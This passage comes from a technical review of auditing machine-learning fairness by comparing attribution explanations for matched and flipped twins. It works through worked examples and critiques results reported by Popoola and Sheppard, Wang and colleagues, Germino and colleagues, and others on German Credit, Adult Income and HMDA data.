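The comparison can fail badly even when the two files are almost identical and the model is group-blind. Let the score be the larger of two features, which a network with a single ReLU can compute, and let the baseline be (0, 0). A woman's file is (1.01, 1) and her twin's is (1, 1.01). Along the path from the baseline to her file, the first feature is always larger, so it gets all the attribution and her vector is (1.01, 0). His is (0, 1.01). The scores are equal, but the vectors are at right angles and the CEC score is 0.71. The attributions jump like this only if the baseline lies exactly on the line where the two features are equal. If it lies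 slightly to one side, they change steeply near that line instead.

The limit for smooth models uses the distance between the complete files, but Popoola and Sheppard measure match quality only on the features they chose for matching. Any other feature can still produce an input gap.

Scaling adds a further problem. Alonso and Martín (2026), in *Some results on the Dunkl–Williams constant*, review an inequality about the distance between two vectors after each has been divided by its length. For ordinary Euclidean length, that distance is at most twice the original distance divided by the sum of the two lengths. The CEC score is half the scaled distance, so

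$$\text{CEC} \leq \frac{\|v - \tilde{v}\|}{\|v\| + \|\tilde{v}\|}.$$

After scaling, the limit on the difference between the vectors is therefore inversely proportional to their original lengths. If both vectors are short, a tiny difference in inputs can produce a high score. No measure of match quality can rule this out, because match quality doesn't measure how far the twins are from the baseline.

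### A group-blind model with a worse score than a discriminating one

Take Model 1 from the previous section, which computes $2x_1 + x_2$ for everyone and ignores the protected attribute. The baseline is (0, 0), the applicant's file is (0.1, 0.1) and her matched twin's is (0.1, −0.2). If the features are in standard deviations, the twins are 0.3 apart, which is a close match. Her attribution vector is (0.2, 0.1) and his is (0.2, −0.2), so the cosine of the angle between them is

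$$\cos\theta = \frac{0.2 \times 0.2 - 0.1 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{0.05} \times \sqrt{0.08}} \approx 0.316.$$

The angle is about 72 degrees and the CEC score is 0.58, compared with 0.21 and 0.16 for the two discriminating models in the earlier examples. An auditor who ranked the three models by these scores would rank the only group-blind one as the least fair.

Moving both people away from the baseline by the same amount changes the result completely:

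| Applicant | Twin | Distance between unscaled vectors | Sum of their lengths | Upper limit on CEC | CEC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.2) | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.3 | 2.58 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| (2.1, 2.1) | (2.1, 1.8) | 0.3 | 9.27 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The model, the gap between the twins and the unscaled difference are the same in every row. The score falls by a factor of about 20 because the vectors get longer. Near the baseline, each contribution is close to zero, so a small change in one feature can reverse the sign of its contribution and change the direction of the whole vector.

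Popoola and Sheppard's baseline is the average for the applicant's own group and label, so the applicants nearest to it are the most typical members of their group, such as women with average finances who repaid their loans. The score is least reliable for them, yet an auditor who looked up the highest-scoring individuals could easily find them at the top of the list.

In a dataset with many features, few people are close to the average on all of them, so very short vectors are rare. But the same arithmetic produces high scores if the twins match on only some of the features. Suppose a group-blind linear model gives equal weight to 20 unrelated, standardised features, and each twin matches the applicant exactly on seven and has the other 13 values of a random person. On average, the matched features account for about 7/20 of each vector's squared length, so the cosine is about 0.35 and the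 CEC score is roughly 0.57. Popoola and Sheppard match twins on seven of the 20 features in German Credit and report a score of 0.56 for an ordinary network. The agreement may be a coincidence, because real features are correlated and have unequal weights, but a score of that size can occur without discrimination.

Their synthetic data suggest the same thing. The labels depended only on ten financial features, which they generated independently of group. The ordinary network predicted these labels almost perfectly, so it had little to gain from using group or its proxies, but its CEC score was still 0.29. Popoola and Sheppard attribute this score to moderate procedural bias that they built into the data, but they built in only a difference between the groups on five proxy features that had no effect on the labels. Imperfect matches on the ten financial features seem a more likely cause.

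Nor do such scores violate the standard in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which covers only people whose task-relevant features are equal.

### Evidence from models built to be fair

Researchers can test how much the inputs matter by auditing a model they have good reason to consider fair. Wang and colleagues' German Credit network, described earlier, is the clearest case. It scored 0.525 on their measure, where 1 is ideal, and 0.708 when the matches were better.

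Neither set of matches was close. The average distance was 2.772 in the first set and 2.331 in the second. If spread evenly over the model's 15 features, these distances amount to differences of about 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations per feature. The twins in the group-blind example above differ by much less.

GPF_FAE is a p-value, so it would average about 0.5 if the men's and women's attribution vectors were unrelated samples from the same distribution. It gets close to 1 only when good matching makes the two sets more alike than random shuffles of the same vectors would be. The value of 0.525 is therefore about what a fair model should get when the matches are too loose to make much difference. It is also far above 0.05, the threshold below which a model is called unfair, so the poor matches did not cause a false positive here. They would be more likely to cause one if the model used features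 on which men and women differ, because loosely matched twins would then carry those differences into the explanations and push the p-value toward zero.

The logistic regression models described earlier gave a similar result. When they put no weight on the protected attribute, the measure was close to 1 on eight datasets, but on German Credit it was below 0.60 and varied widely between the ten runs.

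Wang and colleagues then examined match quality on the Dutch data, which has 60,420 records with 11 features. They again used a network they had built to be fair, and varied the number of records they could draw twins from, always with half from each sex. With few records, the twins were far apart and the measure was low. As the pool grew, the average distance between twins fell steadily and the measure rose, until it levelled off at about 1,200 records. The model did not change, so only the selection of people could have caused the improvement.

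This is why they advise drawing pairs from at least 1,000 records, though they caution that the number may vary with the dataset and its number of features. The advice is also specific to their own measure, which compares whole sets of explanations and does not scale the vectors. A larger pool would bring the twins closer under CEC too, but it would not lengthen the vectors of people near the baseline.

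### Putting the flipped twin in between

An auditor can separate the two sources of difference by adding a third file. Between the applicant $x$ and her matched twin $\tilde{x}$, insert her flipped twin $x^{f}$, and explain all three scores from the same baseline. Then

$$v(x) - v(\tilde{x}) = \underbrace{v(x) - v(x^{f})}_{\text{group part}} + \underbrace{v(x^{f}) - v(\tilde{x})}_{\text{input part}},$$

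where $v$ is the attribution vector. The first two files differ only in the protected attribute. The last two have the same value for it and differ only in the other features. For a group-blind model the group part is exactly zero, so this step would have cleared the model that scored 0.58.

Model 3 shows what the extra file can reveal. The applicant has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and $a = 0$. Her matched twin has $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0.4$ and $a = 1$. The auditor can flip either person's file, and the table gives both versions:

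| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $a$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant minus matched twin | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 | 1.2 |
| Group part, flipping the applicant | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Input part, flipping the applicant | 0 | +0.9 | +0.3 | 1.2 |
| Group part, flipping the twin | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0.6 |
| Input part, flipping the twin | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Model 3 gives $x_2$ more weight for the twin's group, as the negative entries in both group parts show. The twin's low value of $x_2$ hides this in the raw comparison, so the first row suggests that the model favours the applicant on both features.

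The two versions give different estimates of how much of the 1.2-point gap between the applicant and her twin comes from group membership. Flipping the applicant's file leaves her score unchanged, which suggests that none of the gap does. Flipping the twin's file raises his score by 0.6 points, half the gap. Both results are correct, because the effect of belonging to group 1 under this model depends on a person's features. An auditor can report both results or average them. Averaging gives a group part of (0.5, −0.35, 0.15).

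The published precedent is Koh's method, which switches the prediction rule and the population separately and averages the results from the two possible orders. But it explains a difference in average outcomes, not a difference between two people's attribution vectors. A version for attribution vectors can be derived algebraically, though none of the papers on comparing explanations uses it. That version has the same weaknesses as the flipped twin, including the risk that the altered file describes an improbable person.

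### Control comparisons

An auditor can also estimate the effect of the inputs by running a group-blind model on the same pairs, since any difference it shows must come from the files. The closest published example is the set of models that Wang and colleagues trained on features nearly uncorrelated with the protected attribute. They used these models to check their measure, but an auditor could train one as a control. However, a separately trained model may weigh the ordinary features differently, so the inputs may produce larger or smaller gaps in it than in the model under audit.

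If the audited model takes sex as an input, the auditor can get a group-blind version without training one, by giving both twins and the baseline the same value for sex. This, too, follows from the algebra and is not a published procedure. The auditor should run it once with each value, because the two versions can have different weights.

Input differences can conceal discrimination as well as imitate it, so the control's CEC score should not be subtracted from the original score. In the Model 3 example with the matched twin, the actual score is 0.10, compared with 0.13 when both people are in group 0 and 0.21 when both are in group 1. The discriminating model scores lower than either of its group-blind versions because the change in weights and the difference in inputs partly cancel. Unscaled vectors are easier to work with because their parts add up to the whole.

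A third control uses pairs from the same group. For each woman and her male twin, the auditor finds another woman who is about as far from her as the twin is, then compares both pairs' explanations using the same baseline. If the explanations differ as much within pairs of women as within mixed pairs, sex probably isn't responsible for the difference. This control works for any model the auditor can explain and doesn't require improbable records. It also accounts for the abrupt gradient changes in a ReLU network, because they affect same-sex and mixed pairs alike.

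Alvarez and Ruggieri provide a precedent by comparing the decisions made for two sets of near neighbours. The auditor chooses the number of people in each set, the similarity measure and the level of statistical significance required to trust a claim of discrimination. Comparing attribution vectors in this way is again an extension that follows from the reasoning above.

Even when mixed pairs and same-sex pairs are equally far apart in their inputs, a group-blind model can produce larger attribution differences for the mixed pairs. This can happen if the model gives postcode a lot of weight and men and women tend to live in different districts. Mixed pairs may then differ mainly on postcode, while same-sex pairs differ on something that hardly affects the score. An auditor who finds larger differences in mixed pairs should check which features produce them before concluding that the model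 applies different weights to men and women.

Every audit with matched twins should also report how far apart the twins are. Wang and colleagues already publish average distances for their German Credit tests. Popoola and Sheppard say they monitor distances and the share of people with a match, but they don't publish the figures. The distance should cover all the features the model uses, not just those used for matching. For a CEC score, the auditor should add the unscaled difference and the lengths of the two vectors, so that readers can distinguish a large difference from a small difference between two short vectors.

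## What the experiments found

An auditor would most like to know whether these comparisons give the right answer on models whose fairness is already known. Only Wang and colleagues have come close to testing this. Other researchers have mostly trained networks to do well on a measure and then reported that they do, which is weaker evidence of what the measure detects.

### Models built to be fair or unfair

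Wang and colleagues built a fair and an unfair network for each of nine datasets. One dataset was synthetic, and the other eight contained real data on census records, law students, criminal defendants, bank customers and borrowers. The networks were small, with 32 or 64 hidden units. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

The fair networks never received the protected attribute. They used only features that had a correlation with it below 0.10, or below 0.20 on COMPAS and the law students' records, where every feature correlates with race. The unfair networks received the attribute, but ordinary training did not always make them unfair enough. On four datasets, the researchers resampled favourable cases from the advantaged group until the gap between the groups exceeded 0.10. On COMPAS and the law students' records, they rewarded the network for widening the gap in outcomes.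 They counted a network as unfair once its SHAP values for the protected attribute pushed the two groups' scores in opposite directions.

GPF_FAE cleanly separated the fair networks from the unfair ones. The fair networks scored at least 0.943 on every dataset except German Credit, where the twins were poor matches, and no unfair network scored above 0.012. But the test is partly circular, because the researchers chose the unfair networks by their SHAP values and GPF_FAE also compares SHAP values. If the protected attribute helps almost every man and hurts almost every woman, men's and women's explanations are bound to differ.

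The logistic regression models described earlier avoid this circularity because the researchers set the weight on the protected attribute by hand. GPF_FAE fell as they raised that weight. However, a weight on sex in a logistic model is a flat bonus or penalty, like the one-point deduction in Model 2. None of these models could weigh income differently for men and women, so the experiment in which the true bias is best known does not test the kind of discrimination that motivated the method.

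SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input also agreed almost perfectly on these models. Gradient-times-input multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the model's output with respect to that feature at the applicant's file. For the logit of a logistic model with standardised features, all three methods reduce to weight times value if the baseline is the average case, so close agreement was almost guaranteed. SHAP took 85 seconds on average, but only about 2 seconds on the synthetic data, where the model had three features, and over 140 seconds for the two models with the most features. Integrated gradients took about a second at most.

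The feature-by-feature test also did well on synthetic data, where the truth was known. The label in that data depends partly on group and partly on a proxy that almost copies group, and the test flagged exactly those two features in all ten runs. On Adult Income it always flagged sex and family relationship, and sometimes race or weekly hours. Retraining the networks without the flagged features raised GPF_FAE and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average. These results are good evidence that an auditor can use the comparison to find the right feature. They don't show that the model weighs the proxy differently for each group, because synthetic twins almost always have different proxy values.

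In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues took six real datasets, removed the information about the real protected attribute, and assigned people to two new groups at random, so differences in the inputs could not explain the results. They then rewarded networks for having different slopes for twins from different groups. GPF_FAE was at most 0.013 for all six networks. But the groups' rates of favourable predictions also differed by between 0.21 and 0.47, so an ordinary outcome test would have caught all six.

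The same study includes a confirmed case of models treating groups unequally while producing equal outcomes. The researchers took logistic models trained on data that favoured one group and gave the other group a growing bonus. The gap in outcomes first shrank as the two biases cancelled, while GPF_FAE fell. A demographic parity test would have missed the bonus, but flipping the protected attribute would have exposed it, because the bonus changes every flipped twin's score. No experiment has yet tested a comparison of explanations on a network known to reverse its weights between groups while giving flipped twins the same score.

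### Training with flipped twins

Germino and colleagues trained networks on nine datasets, some of which are among those above. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* confuses the two collections and wrongly says that Wang and colleagues ran tests on data about distance-learning students and diabetes patients, which only Germino and colleagues used.

The researchers trained the main networks on three equally weighted objectives: accurate predictions, equal rates of favourable predictions, and a low EDiff. They trained a FastSHAP explainer alongside each network to supply the explanations during training. They then evaluated the finished networks with a new explainer, so that a network could not score well merely by exploiting the errors of the one it was trained with. The explanations may still have been rough, since FastSHAP's error fell below its starting value on only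 five of the nine datasets.

The researchers ranked nine training methods over ten random splits of each dataset. These are the average ranks for five of the methods, where 1 is best and 9 is worst. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.

| Training method | EDiff | GPF_FAE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDiff alone | 2.49 | 6.53 | 7.92 |
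| All three aims, on growing samples | 3.15 | 4.15 | 4.76 |
| Ordinary network | 6.05 | 4.72 | 2.67 |
| Reductions | 6.96 | 4.57 | 6.65 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 7.45 | 6.77 | 6.88 |

The reductions method retrains a model on reweighted data until the groups' outcomes even out. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict a person's group from the classifier's outputs, and trains the classifier to prevent this.

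The network trained only on EDiff had the best EDiff, the worst AUC and the second-worst GPF_FAE. A network can get a low EDiff by giving everyone almost the same score, because there is then almost nothing to explain for either twin. In a second comparison, networks trained only for equal rates of favourable predictions were useless as predictors, yet they had a better average rank on EDiff (2.23) than networks trained on EDiff itself (3.82). An auditor should therefore check that a model can predict before crediting it for a low EDiff.

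The table also shows that two measures of procedural fairness can give conflicting results for the same model. This makes it more interesting that the joint method had the best average rank on GPF_FAE without being trained on it, though its lead was small. The version trained on full samples averaged 4.02, against 4.72 for the ordinary network, with standard errors of about 0.2.

The study's best-known result is that the joint method gave the best trade-off for 59% of user preferences, compared with 17% for the next-best method. The researchers generated these preferences without users, by considering every way of dividing a total weight of 1 among F1, demographic parity and EDiff. They then counted how often each method had the best weighted score. F1 measures predictive performance by combining precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of positive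 cases the model finds.

The joint method had trained on exactly these three quantities, while its rivals had not trained on EDiff. The 59% is also an average of results that vary a lot. With each protected attribute counted separately, the joint method had the largest share of weightings in seven of 12 tests. One dataset contains only 173 patients, with 272 features each, so the quarter used for testing has about 43 people.

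In one example from the law students' records, the adversarial network had an EDiff of 0.43 and the joint network 0.03, although both predicted success at nearly equal rates for men and women. Germino and colleagues observe that the adversarial network penalised men through the entry for sex to make up for their advantage on other features. Their claim that a law school using it would admit many more men than women with identical grades doesn't follow from the separate entries. Who gains depends on the total of all the differences, and a penalty for being male could cancel or outweigh a larger reward for grades.

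### Training with matched twins

Popoola and Sheppard tested CEC on German Credit, Adult Income, synthetic data and 2024 mortgage records that American lenders filed under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). The protected attribute was sex in the first two datasets and race in the mortgage data.

The training method finds each person's matched twin before training starts. At each step, it computes integrated gradients for a batch of people and their twins, and penalises wrong predictions, unequal error rates and the square of the CEC score. The experiments compared this method with an ordinary network and five methods for fair outcomes, using five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into fifths and tests on each in turn after training on the other four.

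| Data | CEC score, ordinary | CEC score, trained | Regime B, ordinary | Regime B, trained | AUC, ordinary | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.559 | 0.208 | 67.9% | 17.1% | 0.735 | 0.693 |
| Adult Income | 0.478 | 0.083 | 67.8% | 1.0% | 0.907 | 0.876 |
| Synthetic | 0.293 | 0.275 | 38.9% | 30.0% | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| HMDA | 0.360 | 0.159 | 50.7% | 1.0% | 0.998 | 0.995 |

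Training clearly lowers the CEC score on three of the four datasets, which shows that the optimiser works, but a network can lower its score without treating groups more equally. Twins resemble each other on the matching features, so a network that relies more on those features will produce more similar explanations for them. On Adult Income, this would mean relying more on hours and occupation and less on education. The loss of AUC on that dataset is consistent with this explanation, but readers can't check it because Popoola and Sheppard don't publish the attributions from before and after training.

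They also report that no rival beat the trained network on all three measures (F1, equalized odds and CEC score) in any of the 20 test folds. They concede that their method has a structural advantage in this comparison. A network with the lowest CEC score in a fold can't be beaten on all three, whatever its F1 and equalized odds gap.

### Thirty per cent in Regime B with fair labels

The synthetic data offer the best check on what the CEC score measures, because the labels depend only on ten financial features, all of which are in the matching set. The trained network has an AUC of 0.996 and is unlikely to treat the groups differently. Yet 30% of people remain in Regime B after training meant to move everyone out of it.

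Imperfect matching can account for nearly all of the score. With 10,000 people and five folds, each search for a twin covers about 2,000 candidates. If the ten features are normally distributed, the nearest candidate is typically about 1.6 standard deviations away in total. For a group-blind linear model that weights the ten features equally, a rough calculation then gives a CEC score of about 0.27. The ordinary network scored 0.293 and the trained one 0.275. Training probably could barely improve the score, because the network has to use those ten features to predict the label and the twins differ on them.

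The 30% is therefore best read as a false-alarm rate under Popoola and Sheppard's unstated cut-off. Their figures suggest the cut-off was near 0.3. On the synthetic data, the ordinary network's average score was 0.293 and 39% of people were in Regime B. The group-blind model with 20 features, described earlier, scored well above 0.3.

Popoola and Sheppard attribute the higher scores on German Credit and Adult Income to the history of discrimination behind those records. Looser matching would produce the same pattern. On both datasets, the matching set omits much of what a network would use, such as credit history or education, while the matching set for the synthetic data includes everything that affects the label.

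### A network that approves everyone

To find out which part of the training mattered, Popoola and Sheppard trained four networks on German Credit with different penalties:

| Penalties | F1 | Equalized odds gap | CEC score | Regime B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors only | 0.8205 | 0.2615 | 0.578 | 70.5% |
| Plus equalized odds | 0.8401 | 0.3460 | 0.570 | 71.4% |
| Plus CEC | 0.8235 | 0.0000 | 0.233 | 21.0% |
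| All three | 0.8352 | 0.0696 | 0.236 | 23.3% |

In the third row, the equalized odds gap falls to zero, although the model was not trained to reduce it. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that procedural fairness may be the more fundamental goal, with fair outcomes following from it.

There is a simpler explanation. In German Credit, 70% of the borrowers are good risks. A model that approves every applicant has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is

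$$\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 1}{0.7 + 1} = 0.8235,$$

which is exactly the figure in the table. Such a model also has an equalized odds gap of exactly zero, since both groups have true-positive and false-positive rates of 100%. The network almost certainly approved everyone. Popoola and Sheppard do mention near-constant predictions, but only as a problem with penalties heavier than the one they chose.

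The same arithmetic undermines the claim that CEC training barely reduces performance on this dataset. The ordinary network's F1 in the main experiment was 0.826, barely higher than the score from approving everyone. The CEC-trained network scored 0.815, and its approval rates for men and women differed by less than one percentage point, so it may have approved nearly everyone too. AUC is more informative here because it doesn't depend on the threshold, and it fell from 0.735 to 0.693.

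The second row is also weak evidence. Popoola and Sheppard use it to argue that optimising for fair outcomes leaves biased reasoning in place or makes it worse. But the penalty on unequal error rates didn't reduce them, since the equalized odds gap rose from 0.26 to 0.35. The share in Regime B also rose only slightly, from 70.5% to 71.4%. All four shares in the table are exact multiples of 1/210, which suggests a test on 210 people, so that increase would be two people.

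### Do corrections for outcomes make explanations worse?

The main experiment might still show that fairer outcomes come with worse explanations. These are the CEC scores of the ordinary network and the five methods for fair outcomes:

| Method | German Credit | Adult Income | Synthetic | HMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.559 | 0.478 | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Lagrangian penalty | 0.561 | 0.479 | 0.293 | 0.362 |
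| Adversarial debiasing | 0.556 | 0.485 | 0.292 | 0.359 |
| Group thresholds | 0.547 | 0.602 | 0.601 | 0.398 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.536 | 0.582 | 0.612 | 0.389 |
| Reductions | 0.544 | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.394 |

The Lagrangian method penalises unequal error rates during training. The disparate impact remover edits the features before training to make the groups' values more alike. The group-threshold method keeps the trained network unchanged and sets a different approval threshold for each group.

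The results for group thresholds are hard to understand. Changing a threshold doesn't change the network's output score or its gradients, so the CEC score should be the same as for the underlying network. Instead it doubles on the synthetic data and rises by a quarter on Adult Income. Random variation between separately trained networks can't explain this, because the ordinary network's CEC score varied by only 0.003 and 0.008 between folds. Popoola and Sheppard don't say what they explained for this method. They may have fitted a substitute network to its decisions, in which case the scores describe the substitute. There is a similar question about Reductions, which normally produces a random mixture of classifiers with no single gradient.

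The methods themselves may also not have worked properly. Group thresholds are meant to equalise error rates, but on the synthetic data they produced an equalised odds gap of 0.596, compared with 0.049 for the ordinary network. On German Credit, the disparate impact remover had an AUC of 0.512, little better than guessing.

The results for the two methods that adjust a single network during training are more reliable. Their CEC scores are almost identical to the ordinary network's on all four datasets, which suggests that correcting outcomes barely changes how much the explanations for a case and its counterfactual twin differ.

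The regime shares for German Credit support this reading. Three corrections (group thresholds, the disparate impact remover and reductions) raised the share of cases in Regime B, where only the explanations differ, from about 68% to about 90%. But the ordinary network also put about 24% in Regime D, where both predictions and explanations differ, so about 92% of cases already had different explanations before correction. The corrections changed how often twins received different predictions, while the share with different explanations stayed roughly the same.

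The paper also has errors in its reporting. The text gives the trained network's CEC score on the HMDA data as 0.26, while the table gives 0.159. Popoola and Sheppard attribute the smaller improvement on HMDA to modern regulation, but the table's figure represents a 56% reduction, close to the 63% on German Credit. They also say that every comparison method left most people in Regime B, although on the synthetic data three of the six left only about 40% in that regime.

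Some of the HMDA figures are impossible. The table gives the trained network an average AUC of 0.995 over five folds, with a standard deviation of 0.078. An AUC can't exceed 1, so five values with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 0.011. The ordinary network's AUC of 0.998 is also suspicious, because real mortgage records are rarely so predictable. The inputs may have included information that lenders add only after deciding.

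### How closely outcomes and explanations are related

*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* compared the equalized odds gap with GCIG across 140 networks, trained with seven methods on four datasets with five folds each. The correlation was 0.244, so the equalized odds gap accounted for only 5.9% of the variation in GCIG. Within single datasets, the correlation ranged from −0.117 on COMPAS to 0.383 on German Credit, and only the German Credit correlation was statistically significant.

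The paper infers from a weak correlation that outcome fairness and procedural fairness are partly separate. They may be, but the correlation could be weak for other reasons. The German Credit test sets have only 200 people each, and the ordinary network's equalized odds gap varied by 0.125 between folds. Noise that large would weaken any real relationship. The 140 models are also not independent, because folds share most of their training data. And GCIG partly measures how far apart the groups' average features are, so it would be an imperfect measure of unequal reasoning even without noise.

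The one significant correlation probably comes from the paper's own method, FairX, which trains a network to reduce both quantities. On German Credit, the correlation across the seven methods' average results is about 0.65, but it falls to about 0.06 when FairX is excluded.

The paper's most striking example comes from COMPAS, where several methods have the same equalized odds gap of 0.023 but GCIG values that differ by a factor of more than five. The networks there reached an F1 of 0.967, but Wang and colleagues got an accuracy of 68% on COMPAS, which suggests that one of the networks' input features revealed the label. The GCIG values are also inconsistent between tables. An ordinary network scores 0.193 on COMPAS in the main results but 0.030 in a later table, which is lower than FairX's 0.034 in the main results. A different way of scaling the vectors might explain part of this, but FairX's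 score fell much less, from 0.034 to 0.023.

Other studies differ on how training a network for fair outcomes affects its explanations. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of equalising the rates of favourable predictions. GPF_FAE stayed near zero where it had been low, and by that measure the networks for COMPAS and the law students' records went from fair to unfair. In *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?*, Yang and Howe (2024) found that training for fair outcomes also tended to narrow the gap between groups' explanations, although their theory doesn't guarantee it. They compared each group's average explanation, so differences between individual twins could have cancelled out.

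Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that training on explanations can improve outcomes. They penalised differences between twins' gradients during training, then graded the networks with SHAP instead of the training measure, which makes the test less circular. Across seven datasets, the average GPF_FAE rose from 0.158 to 0.917, the average demographic parity gap fell from 0.191 to 0.122, and accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. On COMPAS, the outcome gap grew slightly, from 0.239 to 0.261, even though GPF_FAE rose to 0.982.

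Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or critique of the CEC experiments. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a related test that trains a second classifier to predict people's group from the explanations of their cases. If it succeeds, the explanations differ between the groups. As described, the test compares whole groups instead of each case with its twin, so the second classifier could also succeed on a group-blind model whose inputs differ between the groups.

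## Discrimination that the comparison misses

A low score on one of these measures is reassuring only if a discriminating model would have scored higher. Several kinds of discrimination leave a person and her twin with the same attribution vector, or with vectors that differ so little that averaging hides the difference.

### A flat penalty

Suppose a lender's model deducts 0.4 points from every woman's score and approves anyone who scores at least 0. With a male baseline that scores 0, one woman's income contributes +1.2 and her debt −0.3, so she scores 0.5 and her male counterfactual twin scores 0.9. As with Model 2, the whole penalty appears in the attribution for sex. An auditor who compares only the attributions for income and debt will find them identical, even though the lender refuses women whose other features add up to between 0 and 0.4 and approves men with the same features.

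An auditor might leave out the entry for sex because Theorem 1 of Popoola and Sheppard covers only the other features. Comparing the twins' total scores prevents this mistake, because the scores differ by 0.4 points and income and debt don't explain the difference.

### Direct and induced discrimination

Removing the protected attribute from the inputs eliminates a flat penalty, but the model may then discriminate in a way that flipped twins can't reveal. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call discrimination direct if the protected attribute unlawfully influences a decision while all other features stay the same. They call it induced if dropping the attribute changes the influence of other features associated with it.

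In their example, clerks set loan interest rates by salary and race, and ignore the applicant's neighbourhood. A lender then trains a model on the clerks' decisions without race as an input. As a numerical illustration, suppose race is coded as +1 for white applicants and −1 for everyone else, with equal numbers of each. Salary is unrelated to race or neighbourhood, and neighbourhood wealth has a correlation of 0.6 with race. All three features average zero.

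| | Interest rate (%) | Difference between flipped twins | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 10 − salary − race | 2 | 2 |
| Model trained without race | 10 − salary − 0.6 × neighbourhood | 0 | 0.72 |

The model uses neighbourhood only because it helps reproduce how the clerks treated race. More than a third of the original gap remains, but a case and its flipped twin now have identical attribution vectors.

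When a model discriminates directly, the twins' attributions for race differ. An auditor can detect induced discrimination by explaining the same applicant under two models. For an applicant whose neighbourhood value is −1, neighbourhood contributes nothing to the clerks' rate but adds 0.6 points to the second model's. Comparing two people under the second model alone doesn't show that its weight on neighbourhood is new.

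Grabowicz and colleagues found the same effect in logistic regression models trained on synthetic data. As they raised the correlation between one feature and the protected attribute, that feature gained influence in the model trained without the attribute. To remove this effect, they train the model with the attribute and then average its predictions over the attribute's values in the population. In the loan example, this gives everyone a rate of 10 − salary.

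They measure influence in two ways. The marginal direct effect is the average change in the output $y$ when the protected attribute goes from $z$ to $z'$:

$$\text{MDE}(z', z) = E_X\big[y(X, z') - y(X, z)\big],$$

where $X$ stands for the other features of a person drawn at random from the whole population. This average can miss a change of weights. In Model 3, moving someone to group 1 changes the score by $x_2 - x_1$, which is positive for some people and negative for others. If the two features have the same average, the marginal direct effect is zero. Their second measure averages the absolute SHAP values, so opposite effects don't cancel.

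### An irrelevant feature with the same weight for everyone

A model can apply the same rule to everyone and still harm a group if the rule is bad. *PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2023) gives the example of height, which may be a valid criterion for hiring firefighters but is probably just a proxy for sex when hiring a chief executive. Suppose a model for hiring executives adds a point for every 10 centimetres above average height. A man and a woman who are both 165 centimetres tall get the same contribution from height, so their explanations match. The comparison tests whether the model applies the same criteria to both people, but not whether those criteria are relevant to the job.

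In a toy example from the same paper, a model predicts that pupils who attend School 2 or have a low IQ will fail. It predicts failure for four of five girls and three of five boys, but two girls and three boys actually fail. The model never uses sex, so comparing a pupil with a twin whose sex is flipped could not reveal a problem.

Goethals and colleagues found a similar pattern in real student records. Girls had higher average marks than boys (12.25 against 11.41), but more of them attended the school with the lower average. A model trained with sex as an input gave boys favourable predictions 4.3 percentage points more often than girls. When the researchers retrained the model without sex, the gap grew to 11.5 points, because the first model had partly offset the effect of school by favouring girls. Three boys would have received a favourable prediction from the first model if their files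 had said "female", and no girl would have gained from the opposite change. The first model would therefore have failed a flipped-twin test and the second would have passed, even though its outcomes were less equal.

Their own method, PreCoF, can find the feature responsible. For each person with an unfavourable prediction, it changes one feature at a time and records which changes reverse the decision. It then compares how often changing each feature does this in the two groups. In the toy example, the model predicts that four girls and three boys will fail. Changing schools would reverse the prediction for all four girls but only one of the boys. The researchers leave it to policymakers to decide whether school is a justifiable criterion.

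### Values close to the baseline

A feature at its baseline value contributes nothing, so an audit can miss unequal weights on a yes/no feature in most of the cases it examines. Suppose 2% of applicants have defaulted on a loan before, and the model deducts 1 point from men with a past default and 3 points from women. The auditor uses flipped twins and gives each baseline the twin's own sex, so that the comparison shows the full change in weight. The baseline value for past default is the average, 0.02.

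| | Contribution for a man | Contribution for a woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past default | +0.02 | +0.06 | 0.04 |
| Past default | −0.98 | −2.94 | 1.96 |

The difference is close to zero for 98% of applicants and averages about 0.08 over everyone. An auditor who picks 50 people at random has a 36% chance of choosing nobody with a past default, and would then see hardly any sign of the problem.

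### Small groups in a large average

An average can also hide severe treatment of a few people. Suppose a model deducts 2 points only from Black women, and that Black women and Black men each make up 3% of applicants. Flipping sex changes the score by 2 points for those 6% and has no effect on the rest. With a white man as the baseline, EDiff is 0.12, the same as for a model that deducts 0.12 points from every woman.

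Auditors can report results separately for each combination of sex and race, but small groups give unreliable estimates. Goethals and colleagues trust a pattern only when both groups in the test data are large enough. They left out the German Credit dataset because too few people in each group had a bad outcome.

Popoola and Sheppard designed another measure, Multi-Category Explanation Stability Disparity, for combinations of attributes. It tests how much each group's explanations change when the inputs change slightly, rather than comparing twins. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, it pulls the estimate for each small group toward the overall average. A group of $n$ people keeps a share $n/(n+\lambda)$ of its deviation from that average, where the auditor chooses $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 20$, a group of 20 people keeps half. This reduces false alarms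 but also makes a real problem in a small group look less serious. The measure partly compensates by giving extra weight to the groups with the least stable explanations.

### The impossibility theorems

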